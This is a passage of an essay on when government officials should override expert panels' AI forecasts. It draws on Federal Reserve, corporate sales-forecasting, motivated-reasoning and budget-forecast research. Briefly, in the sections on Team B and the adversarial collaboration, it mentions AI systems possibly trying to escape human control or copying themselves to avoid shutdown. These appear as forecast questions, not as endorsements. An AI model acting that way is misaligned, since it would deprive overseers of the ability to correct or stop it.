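Supporters of revising AI forecasts can reasonably cite that finding, because much AI news has no close precedent. But the Federal Reserve's staff rely partly on models fitted to past data, which are likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions, while the people on an AI panel can already allow for such conditions when they answer. An official's case for revising the panel's forecast is stronger in uncertain times mainly when new evidence has appeared that the panel hasn't seen.

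The committee also seems to have followed opinion outside the Federal Reserve. Nunes, in *Do Central Banks' Forecasts Take Into Account Public Opinion and Views?*, compared the committee's forecasts with those of the White House and private forecasters. Whether either of these was above or below the staff forecast predicted the direction of the committee's departure from it at least three quarters of the time. The White House's inflation forecasts had a mean squared error of 1.26, compared with 0.76 for the staff's over the same period, so moving towards them reduced accuracy.

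Nunes points out that the committee's role includes representing a range of public views, and that forecasting experts often recommend weighting different sources equally. But a minister may mistake a strong public mood about AI for new evidence when it rests on the same articles that the panel's members read before they answered.

Policymakers may add more by describing risks than by changing the central forecast. Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023), in a paper also called *The FOMC versus the Staff*, used language-processing software to analyze 77 meeting transcripts from 1979 to 2017 and the staff reports for the same meetings. The committee's discussion of risks helped predict unusually high or low growth and unemployment, beyond what the forecasts already showed. An official who is similarly good at judging risks could override a panel by widening its range without changing its median.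 The official would then be claiming only that the panel was too confident.

#### Worst cases presented as forecasts

Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, argue that Romer and Romer's test is unfair because the committee's published numbers describe a worst case rather than what members expect to happen. In their account, members distrust the staff's model and want a policy that will work tolerably well even if the model is wrong. To find one, they imagine an opponent who introduces the most damaging errors into the model but is penalized more for larger errors, and they choose the policy that does best against this opponent. The numbers they publish describe the economy as it would be if the model had those errors.

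Ellison and Sargent built a small model of an economy run like this and simulated 68 forecasts. When they applied Romer and Romer's regression to the results, the weights for inflation were 1.22 on the staff's forecasts and −0.16 on the committee's, close to the real figures. The simulated committee was also less accurate than its staff, even though it set policy sensibly. Vincent Reinhart, a former Federal Reserve official, similarly argued that the real committee's members "can be bad forecasters and good policymakers" if their range of views informs the decision.

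The regression can't separate deliberate worst cases from poor forecasts, because either would get a weight of about zero. The committee's unemployment forecasts were slightly lower than the staff's on average, which looks like optimism and seems to conflict with the theory. Ellison and Sargent reply that low unemployment can signal future inflation. But to reproduce the real pattern, they had to assume that members had almost no doubts about how the staff thought the economy would develop, and serious doubts about the staff's reading of its current state. The transcripts contain evidence for both explanations. Greenspan spoke of insurance in 1991, but he also said he thought the staff's inflation forecast was too high.

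Even if the theory is right, it supports preparing for a worst case, not calling that case a forecast, and a minister can prepare for it without changing the panel's number.

### How far the Federal Reserve's record applies to AI

The staff forecast was about a week old when members gave their own forecasts of the economy up to a year and a half ahead. Two weeks of extra data seldom change such a forecast by much, so D, the typical squared shift in the right answer, was small. A full override helps only if D exceeds the official's own squared error, which was unlikely here.

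An official who changes LEAP's forecast the day after it comes out is in a similar position to the committee, but probably a weaker one, because committee members see most of their forecasts resolve within about eighteen months, far sooner than an official who adjusts a forecast for 2030. Romer and Romer warn that policymakers in other countries, who are less often experts, are even less likely to improve on their staff's forecasts.

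This evidence is much less useful to an official whose panel answered ten months ago. During AI Digest's survey, one announcement moved the median forecast for FrontierMath by about 40 points in a few weeks. The Federal Reserve's record contains no comparable test of leaving an old forecast unchanged after news that big.

The Bank of Canada gives its policymakers more time and information. Its Governing Council sees the staff projections and then, over the following weeks, receives surveys of businesses and consumers and an update on financial conditions. Binder and Sekkel report that the council's published forecasts have been more accurate than the staff's on inflation but not on growth. In the United States, the committee did better on growth and worse on inflation, so the two records don't support a general rule about which subjects policymakers understand best. The Canadian result shows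 that people who receive new evidence after seeing an expert forecast can improve it.

### What managers did to sales forecasts

Companies provide far more cases. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected 66,068 forecasts from a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household products and a retailer for *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006). Software first projected each product's sales for the next month or week from its past sales. Managers then met to consider promotions, customers' plans and other information, and changed some of the projections.

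The three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer changed about one in ten, and it had so many products that the four companies together changed only 19%. The table shows errors as a percentage of actual sales, before and after the managers' changes. A change was in the wrong direction if, for example, managers raised a forecast and sales were below the software's original number.

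| Change | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% | 20.5% |

Downward changes improved accuracy on every measure. At the manufacturers, upward changes slightly reduced the median error but raised the mean, because some were far too large. Error was measured as a percentage of actual sales, which exaggerates the contrast a little. Forecasting 200 sales and making 100 is a 100% error, but forecasting 100 and making 200 is only a 50% error. However, managers also chose the wrong direction more often when they raised a forecast than when they lowered one, and that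 difference doesn't depend on how the size of the error is measured.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame the upward changes on optimism encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that the manufacturers' changes reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points, and that banning upward changes would have increased the reduction to more than 20 points. The larger figure seems to be an average over the downward changes alone. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the manufacturers' managers changed, the reduction would have been about 9 points, still more than twice what they achieved.

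Large changes also did better than small ones. When the manufacturers raised a forecast by more than the median amount, they were right about the direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. For reductions, the figures were 79% and 63%. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports that managers improved average accuracy at three of the four companies, but that their smaller changes often made forecasts worse.

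Fildes and Goodwin think large changes did well because managers needed courage to make them, and so made them only when they had good evidence. A ministry therefore can't improve its overrides simply by banning small ones, since officials could enlarge the changes they already wanted to make. A small change may also be a partial adjustment based on strong but uncertain evidence, which is very different from a manager nudging a number because it looks wrong. A ministry can distinguish the two only if officials record their evidence and the full change they first had in mind.

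The retailer's very inaccurate upward changes have another explanation. Fildes and Goodwin found that the managers were often estimating a level that sales would rarely exceed, to keep the shops from running out of stock. The managers called this number a forecast and had never decided how small the risk of running out should be. Fildes and Goodwin could ask the managers what they were doing, whereas Ellison and Sargent had to infer that the Federal Reserve's committee was doing something similar.

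#### Why a panel is harder to improve on

The software used only past sales, so managers had plenty to add, such as news that a supermarket was about to cut its prices. The retailer's software was also rather inaccurate, since assuming that next week's sales would equal the latest known figure gave smaller errors. An expert panel on AI has already considered the public evidence up to the day it answered, so an official can usually add only what has happened since or what the panel couldn't see.

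*Man vs. Model?* (1990) compares economic models' forecasts with the same forecasts after experts adjusted them, and finds that the adjustments improved accuracy more often than not. The Federal Reserve's staff forecast already includes that kind of judgement, and the committee found it much harder to improve on. A fresh panel forecast also includes expert judgement, so it is more like the staff's forecast than a model's.

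The finding about upward changes doesn't apply directly to AI forecasts. Managers usually wanted higher sales, whereas an official might hope for fast AI progress or fear it, and past AI forecasts have more often been too low than too high. But the companies' experience still gives officials reason to be wary of changing a forecast in the direction they would like, a problem that also affects government budget forecasts.

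### The broken-leg exception

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of when a person should overrule a formula. The formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, yet his injury makes it very unlikely that he will go.

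A confidential briefing that an AI has already done what the panel thought unlikely would be a broken leg, because it would nearly settle the question. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was a broken leg for the same reason, for a ministry asking whether AI would solve a Millennium problem. An impressive new model usually isn't one, because it only makes the event more or less likely.

People see exceptions far too often. The food manufacturer changed 92% of its forecasts, and those can't all have been exceptions. Fildes and colleagues also review laboratory studies in which people adjusted statistical forecasts without any extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept making such adjustments even while a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

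Plausible reasons are easy to find. Fildes and Goodwin retell a story from December 2003, after US forces had captured Saddam Hussein. The price of US government bonds rose, then fell half an hour later, and a news channel used the capture to explain both movements.

The company data can't show exactly how often managers invoked an exception wrongly, because a change made for a genuine reason can still be in the wrong direction. Suppose a promotion will add 10 sales, but sales normally vary around the software's forecast with a standard deviation of 20. Sales will still fall below the original forecast about 31% of the time. At the manufacturers, 32% of all changes were in the wrong direction. Every manager could therefore have had a true reason, but if so, the typical reason was far too weak to count as a broken leg. If the effect were three times the standard deviation, the change would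 be in the wrong direction only about once in 700 cases.

The manufacturers didn't seem to learn from their mistakes. After they changed a product's forecast in the wrong direction, their next change to that forecast was wrong 33% of the time, almost exactly the usual rate. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that poor records are part of the reason. In their survey, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for their changes, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Before changing a panel's forecast, an official can at least write down what fact the panel lacked and why that fact nearly settles the question. If the official finds it hard to explain why, the evidence probably justifies only a partial adjustment.

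### Half model and half manager

Averaging a person's forecast with a statistical model's is an alternative to letting one overrule the other. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five business forecasting tasks and found that combining the model's forecast with the manager's always beat using either alone. On average, the combination explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, a 16% gain, which implies a rise from roughly 56% to 65%. They suggest weighting the two equally.

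The rule works when the two make different mistakes. Suppose both are right on average, the model's squared error is 1 and the manager's is v, and the correlation between their errors is r. The expected squared error of the equal mix is

(1 + v + 2r√v) / 4

If the manager's squared error is twice the model's and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, an equal mix of the two forecasts has 0.89 times the model's squared error. If the correlation is 0.9, the mix has 1.39 times the model's squared error. At this level of skill, adding the manager's forecast improves on the model only if the correlation is below about 0.35.

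The correlation may well be that low for a manager who knows about a price cut and a model based on five years of sales, but it is probably higher for an official and an AI panel, at least when the panel's forecast is new. The official and the panel have followed the same companies and read about the same benchmarks, so whatever misleads the panel is likely to mislead the official too. Averaging the panel's forecasts also removes much of its members' random error, which makes v larger. Giving the official half the weight would then usually make the forecast worse.

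Major news can change this, because the panel's error then comes mostly from what has happened since it answered, and the official doesn't share that error. In the earlier example with a typical shift of one doubling, moving halfway did almost as well as moving the best fraction. The official should still write down their own forecast without looking at the panel's number again. Blattberg and Hoch combined separate forecasts, whereas the managers in the later study started from the software's number and changed it. An official who adjusts the panel's number and then averages the result with the panel's number could discount the news twice.

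## Motivated reasoning by officials and advocates

An official who adjusts a panel's forecast is usually defending a policy as well as trying to make the forecast accurate. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one already wants. Unlike random error, it pushes every override in the same direction, so it adds to B, the official's bias, in the formula for partial adjustment.

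### How a preference gets into a forecast

Suppose a panel gives a harmful use of AI a 20% chance, and six independent pieces of news arrive before the next round. Three are each 1.5 times as likely to appear if the harm is coming as if it isn't, and the reverse is true of the other three. They cancel out, so the forecast should stay at 20%.

A minister who wants a safeguard and revises only in response to the three alarming items ends up at 46%, while one who opposes it and revises only in response to the three reassuring items ends up at 7%. Each individual revision is sound, as in the earlier case of an official who made only the increases.

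Either minister can overlook evidence without meaning to, because staff bring a minister the news they know he wants to hear. Reassuring news about AI is also often that something didn't happen, such as a model failing to complete a dangerous task, and few people call meetings to discuss such results.

A preference can also affect how much weight an official gives each piece of news. If the first minister revises the forecast after all six items but treats each reassuring one as only 1.2 times as likely if the harm isn't coming as if it is, the forecast rises to 33%.

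Motivated reasoning can also determine when people stop looking for evidence. Suppose 20 test results come in, ten alarming and ten reassuring, and three of each ten have a hidden flaw that makes them worthless. The minister's staff check the reassuring results and discard the three flawed ones, but accept all the alarming results unchecked. They now count ten alarming results against seven reassuring ones, although only seven on each side are sound. If each result changes the odds by a factor of 1.2, the three extra alarming results raise the forecast from 20% to 30%. The staff were right to discard the flawed results, but they should have checked the alarming ones too.

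### Experiments on officials

In November 2014, 954 Danish city councillors took part in experiments on how they read performance figures. Some saw made-up numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools and had to work out the percentages themselves. At one school 84% of parents were satisfied, and at the other 75%. Other councillors saw similar figures for road maintenance.

When the suppliers were labelled A and B, 73% to 77% of councillors picked the better one, and their views on privatisation made no difference. When the suppliers were labelled "public" and "private", councillors who most favoured the kind that had done better were right 84% to 98% of the time, while those who most favoured the other kind were right only 38% to 61% of the time.

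More evidence didn't help in a third experiment, in which councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider had done better, the gap between its natural supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from supporters, who got better at finding the answer they liked, while opponents hardly changed. The gap grew by about as much when the public provider had done better, but that increase wasn't statistically significant.

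In a related experiment with 889 councillors, having to explain their answers made their accuracy depend more on whether the correct answer was welcome. Those who simply gave an answer were right 57% of the time when the correct answer was most unwelcome and 92% when it was most welcome, a gap of 35 points. Among those told beforehand that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed, the figures were 44% and 98%, a gap of 54 points. Members of the public seemed to respond the other way, with the gap shrinking from 51 points to 34, although that change was only marginally significant.

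In a separate test, councillors who had to justify their answers spent 21% longer reading the figures, so lack of effort doesn't explain the councillors' result. Only experienced councillors showed the effect. When the figures were unwelcome, they more often argued from something else, such as local conditions. Making officials write down their reasons for an override may therefore not lead a ministry to better overrides, though it will give auditors a record they can use.

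The councillors answered quick questions about imaginary suppliers, with nothing at stake. Some may also have drawn on what they knew about real public and private services, even though they were asked to judge only the figures.

Career staff might be less partisan than politicians. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,878 employees of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, two organisations whose rules require impartiality. Everyone saw the same four numbers, which in one version meant this:

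| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the skin cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The skin cream seems to do harm, although 223 is the largest number in the table. The staff didn't see the last column, and 65% of them read the figures correctly. Only 45% did when the same numbers described minimum wages and the incomes of the poor.

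Ideology doesn't explain all of the 20-point drop, because the minimum-wage example was also a less clear-cut study. Comparing staff with different views gives better evidence of bias. Staff who most wanted equal incomes were about 6 points less likely than neutral colleagues to notice when the figures showed that minimum wages had lowered the incomes of the poor, and staff who most favoured income differences were about 7 points less likely to notice when the figures showed a rise. These views had no detectable effect on how staff read the skin-cream table. The ideological slant was modest, and a third of staff misread the figures even when they had no reason to care about the answer.

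*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) comes closest to testing how people revise a forecast. Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mostly at events and offices of two development banks. Each person estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment and then saw results from two hypothetical studies, one of which was 2 percentage points above or below that estimate. People who got good news moved further towards the new results than people who got bad news, by about 17% of the distance. When Vivalt and Coville dropped everyone who had moved away from the evidence or overshot it, the difference fell to about 8% and was no longer significant.

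They calculate that after seeing six studies, a typical respondent would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 points, while a perfect reasoner with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The respondent would also be too confident, with a 95% range of 2.2 points instead of 3.2. Researchers were not significantly less biased than policymakers, so having someone with technical training revise the forecast may not remove the problem. However, an error of 9% is small compared with the errors that AI forecasts accumulate in a year.

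Officials can also learn from evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments across 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, in which mayors would pay to see evaluation results, valued larger studies more highly and changed their beliefs when they learned the findings. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment in which strong evidence shifted the attitudes of local officials in the United States. These findings are compatible with motivated reasoning, because people can adjust their beliefs in the right direction after all news and still adjust them more after news they like.

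Officials who resist unwelcome news for long enough may have to correct a forecast all at once. *The Policy Consequences of Motivated Information Processing Among the Partisan Elite* offers suggestive evidence of this from US budgets. Among the budget items that Congress cut, large cuts were more common when Democrats controlled more of the lawmaking institutions. The proposed explanation is that legislators disregard evidence against programmes they favour until a large correction is necessary. This evidence is quite indirect, since political bargaining could produce the same pattern.

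### Optimistic budget forecasts

Governments forecast their own budgets with real money at stake. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts in 33 countries with what happened. On average they were too optimistic, and more so the further ahead they looked:

| Years ahead | Budget balance too optimistic by | Growth rate too optimistic by |
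|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| 3 | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

Much of the budget error came from the growth forecast. When growth fell one point short of the forecast, the budget balance typically fell short by about half a point, so growth alone could account for more than half of the three-year bias. A finance minister can therefore make the budget forecast look better indirectly, by slightly raising the growth forecast. Officials could do the same to an AI forecast by changing an input, such as how quickly companies will adopt a new model.

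Frankel suggests that optimistic bias is larger in longer-range forecasts because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. In 2001 the White House forecast budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it win approval for tax cuts and extra spending. The ten-year outlook soon became a deficit of about the same size. Forecasts of AI in 2030 leave similar room for wishful thinking, and an official who distorts one may have left office before anyone can tell.

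Rules that depend on a forecast can make the bias worse. Euro countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and Frankel found that their forecasts were more biased than those of other countries. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that most euro countries that broke the limit kept forecasting, every year until the crisis of 2010, that their deficits would fall below it. Changing the forecast was easier than changing the budget. Similarly, if a ministry promises to buy a safeguard once the forecast chance of harm reaches 30%, opponents of the safeguard have a reason to argue for a lower forecast.

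Wishful thinking may not explain all of the gap between forecast and outcome, because governments sometimes publish a target and then fail to hold spending down. The bias can also run towards pessimism, depending on what the forecaster will be blamed for. Canada overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, perhaps because the government wanted to be sure of keeping its promise of a balanced budget.

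### The Team B review of 1976

In the mid-1970s, a board of outside advisers to the US president thought that official intelligence estimates understated the progress of Soviet strategic weapons, and proposed that outside experts re-examine the evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the idea off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. In 1976 three groups, together known as Team B, began work, two on technical questions and the third on Soviet objectives.

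The third group's report, which the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints in part, describes its task as determining "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious. Capable people can make a good case for most things, and nobody asked the group whether an equally good case could be made that Soviet objectives were less ambitious. The choice of members also favored the more ambitious reading; Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* describes them as hardline.

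The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concludes that the make-up of the third group predetermined its findings. The committee also criticised how the two sides met, with the intelligence agencies sending fairly junior specialists to argue with well-known and articulate opponents. One-sided accounts leaked to the press. A minister would repeat this mismatch by inviting three famous critics to review a panel's forecast and asking an aide to defend it.

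But the committee thought outside review was legitimate and found some of Team B's criticisms valid, especially on technical questions, where the two sides had a productive exchange. It declined to judge who was right about the Soviet Union. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart was more critical, calling the review little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Even if he was right about the motive, the original estimate could still have been wrong.

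The technical groups probably did better because they had more evidence. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* reports that nearly all intelligence collection and analysis focused on Soviet capabilities, while analysts more often assumed Soviet intentions than stated them. Preferences influence forecasts most where evidence is thin, so an official's wishes should distort a forecast of next year's benchmark scores less than a forecast of whether AI systems will try to escape human control.

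### Who gains from a high or low AI forecast

Campaigners who want governments to restrict AI, campaigners who want them to speed it up, and companies that sell it can all find accurate news to support their case. A campaigner for restrictions could point to the jump in FrontierMath scores. A campaigner for faster development could reply that a safeguard can wait because most executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity. A company bidding for a ministry's contract could cite the same jump and leave out that AI hadn't solved most of the research problems on FrontierMath's list.

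Someone's policy position doesn't always show whether they would prefer a higher or lower forecast. A supporter of faster development may want a high forecast when asking for subsidies and a low one when opposing a safety law. An AI company wants customers to think its models are powerful and regulators to think they are manageable.

Companies' choices about what to publish can mislead officials. OpenAI's own scores for o3 were higher than the ones the AI Digest survey counted, and Anthropic was vaguer about its research speed-up in the public version of its August 2026 risk report than in the private one. Neither case shows what the company intended, but an official who relied on the published accounts would have overestimated o3's performance and perhaps underestimated Anthropic's research speed-up.

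Campaigners and researchers can have interests that don't involve money. One reader of a Forecasting Research Institute study argued that people who work on AI safety have a strong personal stake in the danger being real, since it would make them some of the most important people in history. In this reader's view, superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimate of the risk. They may still be somewhat attached to a way of thinking that has served them well, which starts by assuming that the world usually changes slowly.

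#### Interested people who were right

A forecaster's known interest is a reason to check the forecast, but it is poor evidence that the forecast is wrong. In Todd's October 2026 comparison, company leaders were slightly too optimistic about AI, while almost everyone else expected progress to be too slow, and by a larger margin. When leaders said something would happen in six months, a listener who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid AI progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but AI made that kind of progress the following year.

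Company leaders see unreleased models, so some of their accuracy probably came from knowledge rather than luck. But someone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast. Todd covers 18 months of fast progress, so it can't show how accurate the same leaders would be in a slowdown.

The AI Digest survey provides a fairer test. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI soon did about as well as the rest. Respondents as a whole did not exaggerate every danger, even though three quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They overestimated public concern about technology, but they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high within the year, which it did.

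Respondents also went wrong by reasoning about motives. Many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on Cybench, the hacking test, because the scores would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI considers this belief one of two main reasons the respondents' median forecast was 20 points too low. An official who discounts every company claim because the company has something to sell could make a similar mistake.

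### What eight weeks of argument changed

If people disagree about AI only because they cite different news, studying the same material should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff helped find the worried participants.

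The sceptics and the worried participants read, argued online and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts said the project's arguments weren't the reason.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds most. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The median pair of opponents gave forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart, and the institute expected one of the best questions to close about 1.2 points of that gap. Questions about economic effects and progress on many ordinary capabilities were weaker still.

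An official can therefore expect very little of the news before 2030 to settle this dispute. To justify raising his probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20% after a single announcement, he would have to argue that the announcement was about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if one wasn't. An official who makes that jump has almost certainly used the announcement as an opportunity to switch from one group's view of the world to the other's.

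The institute leaves open the possibility that this stubborn disagreement reflects motivated reasoning on one side or both. But it found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and that they agreed on more than their headline forecasts would lead a reader to expect. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics 30%. They disagreed mainly about speed. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. People can honestly believe either date, and correcting for bias would not make them agree.

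### Remedies

#### Saying beforehand what would change the forecast

Choosing triggers in advance limits selective revision only if some of them would lower the forecast. Suppose a minister starts at 20% and thinks a coming test has an even chance of finding a dangerous capability. The minister plans to raise the forecast to 35% if the test finds one and to leave it at 20% otherwise, even though a clean result should lower it to 5%. The forecast after the test will then average 27.5%, which is 7.5 points too high because the minister planned to disregard a clean result.

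The worried participants in the adversarial collaboration passed this kind of check by saying that they would be less concerned if nobody found those dangerous capabilities by 2030. Officials can still rig the list by choosing tests that they expect models to pass soon. Letting someone with the opposite preference choose half of the tests would make that harder, but it wouldn't help with news that nobody anticipated.

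#### Reversing the evidence

Officials can also ask whether they would accept the same evidence if it favoured the other policy. A minister who dismisses a reassuring test because it covered only 15 problems should check whether any alarming test she relied on was just as small. The question is easy to ask, but people who are good at defending a conclusion can usually find a difference between the two cases.

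Hiding the labels is more reliable because it doesn't depend on people being honest with themselves. The Danish councillors' politics stopped mattering when the schools were labelled only A and B. One person at a ministry could remove company names and replace "passed" and "failed" with neutral codes, and another could judge how strong the evidence is before learning which way it points. This should work for test results and surveys, but it won't work for an announcement that everybody has already read about.

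Staff can also help a little by how they present results. Vivalt and Coville found that people took more account of a result's precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals.

#### Separating the forecaster from the decision-maker

Chile gave part of its budget forecasting to outsiders in 2000. As Frankel describes, independent panels of experts estimate the long-run trends that determine how much of a deficit is due to the business cycle, and politicians can't pressure them. Chile's official forecasts have since shown no optimistic bias, even during booms. Chile is only one country, but the arrangement addresses the right problem, because the people who want to spend no longer choose the assumptions that would justify the spending.

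The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence made a similar distinction after Team B: "Policymakers must define the questions, not the answers." The wording of Team B's question shows that this isn't quite enough. If a minister asks an independent panel only whether the risk could be higher than it thought, the panel can hardly answer no.

Independent forecasters can still let their politics bias their judgment. World Bank staff misread figures in line with their own politics despite their duty to be impartial, so a panel needs members who disagree with each other as well as members who don't answer to the minister. Banuri and colleagues cite research showing that American judges voted more ideologically when everyone on the bench came from the same political side. In the researchers' own follow-up, 81 British government economists answered the same questions alone and later in pairs, and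 accuracy rose by 12%. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the economists had already seen the questions that morning.

#### Publishing and scoring every override

A list of overrides can reveal selective revision only if it also records when an official considered news and left the forecast unchanged. In the example of the six pieces of news, each minister's three revisions were correct, and the bias is visible only in the three revisions each minister didn't make.

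The ministry can check for motivated reasoning by comparing each override with the panel's next forecast, made after the panel has seen the same news. Counting upward and downward overrides isn't a fair test, because AI forecasts have more often been too low. An official whose overrides average 5 points above the panel's next forecast, year after year, is probably influenced by a preference or knows something that the panel still doesn't.

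Publicity can change behaviour. Banuri and colleagues mention a study that found basketball referees favoured players from their own group. After the media reported the finding, there was no sign of the bias in later games. Politicians may react differently, given what happened when the Danish councillors had to defend their answers. It may be safer to publish the two numbers and the evidence without asking the minister for a public defence, because a defence would give him a position to protect the next time news arrives.

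Scores take a long time to reveal an official's bias. If an official's overrides typically differ from the panel's next forecast by 10 points at random, it takes about 16 overrides to distinguish a steady bias of 5 points from chance. At two overrides a year, that takes eight years, longer than most ministers stay in one job. Pooling the records of everyone in the ministry would give an answer sooner, but it would show only the biases they share.
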